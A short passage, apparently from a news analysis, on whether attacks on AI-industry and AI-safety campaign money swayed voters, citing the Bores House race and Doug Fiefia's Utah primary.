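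Criticism of industry money may have had more effect on voters than criticism of the safety donors. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin is not neutral, and Public First's Democratic committee had spent about $15 million supporting Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia easily won his primary months after the Examiner publicised his $10,000 from Encode, although voters had other reasons to reject his opponent.
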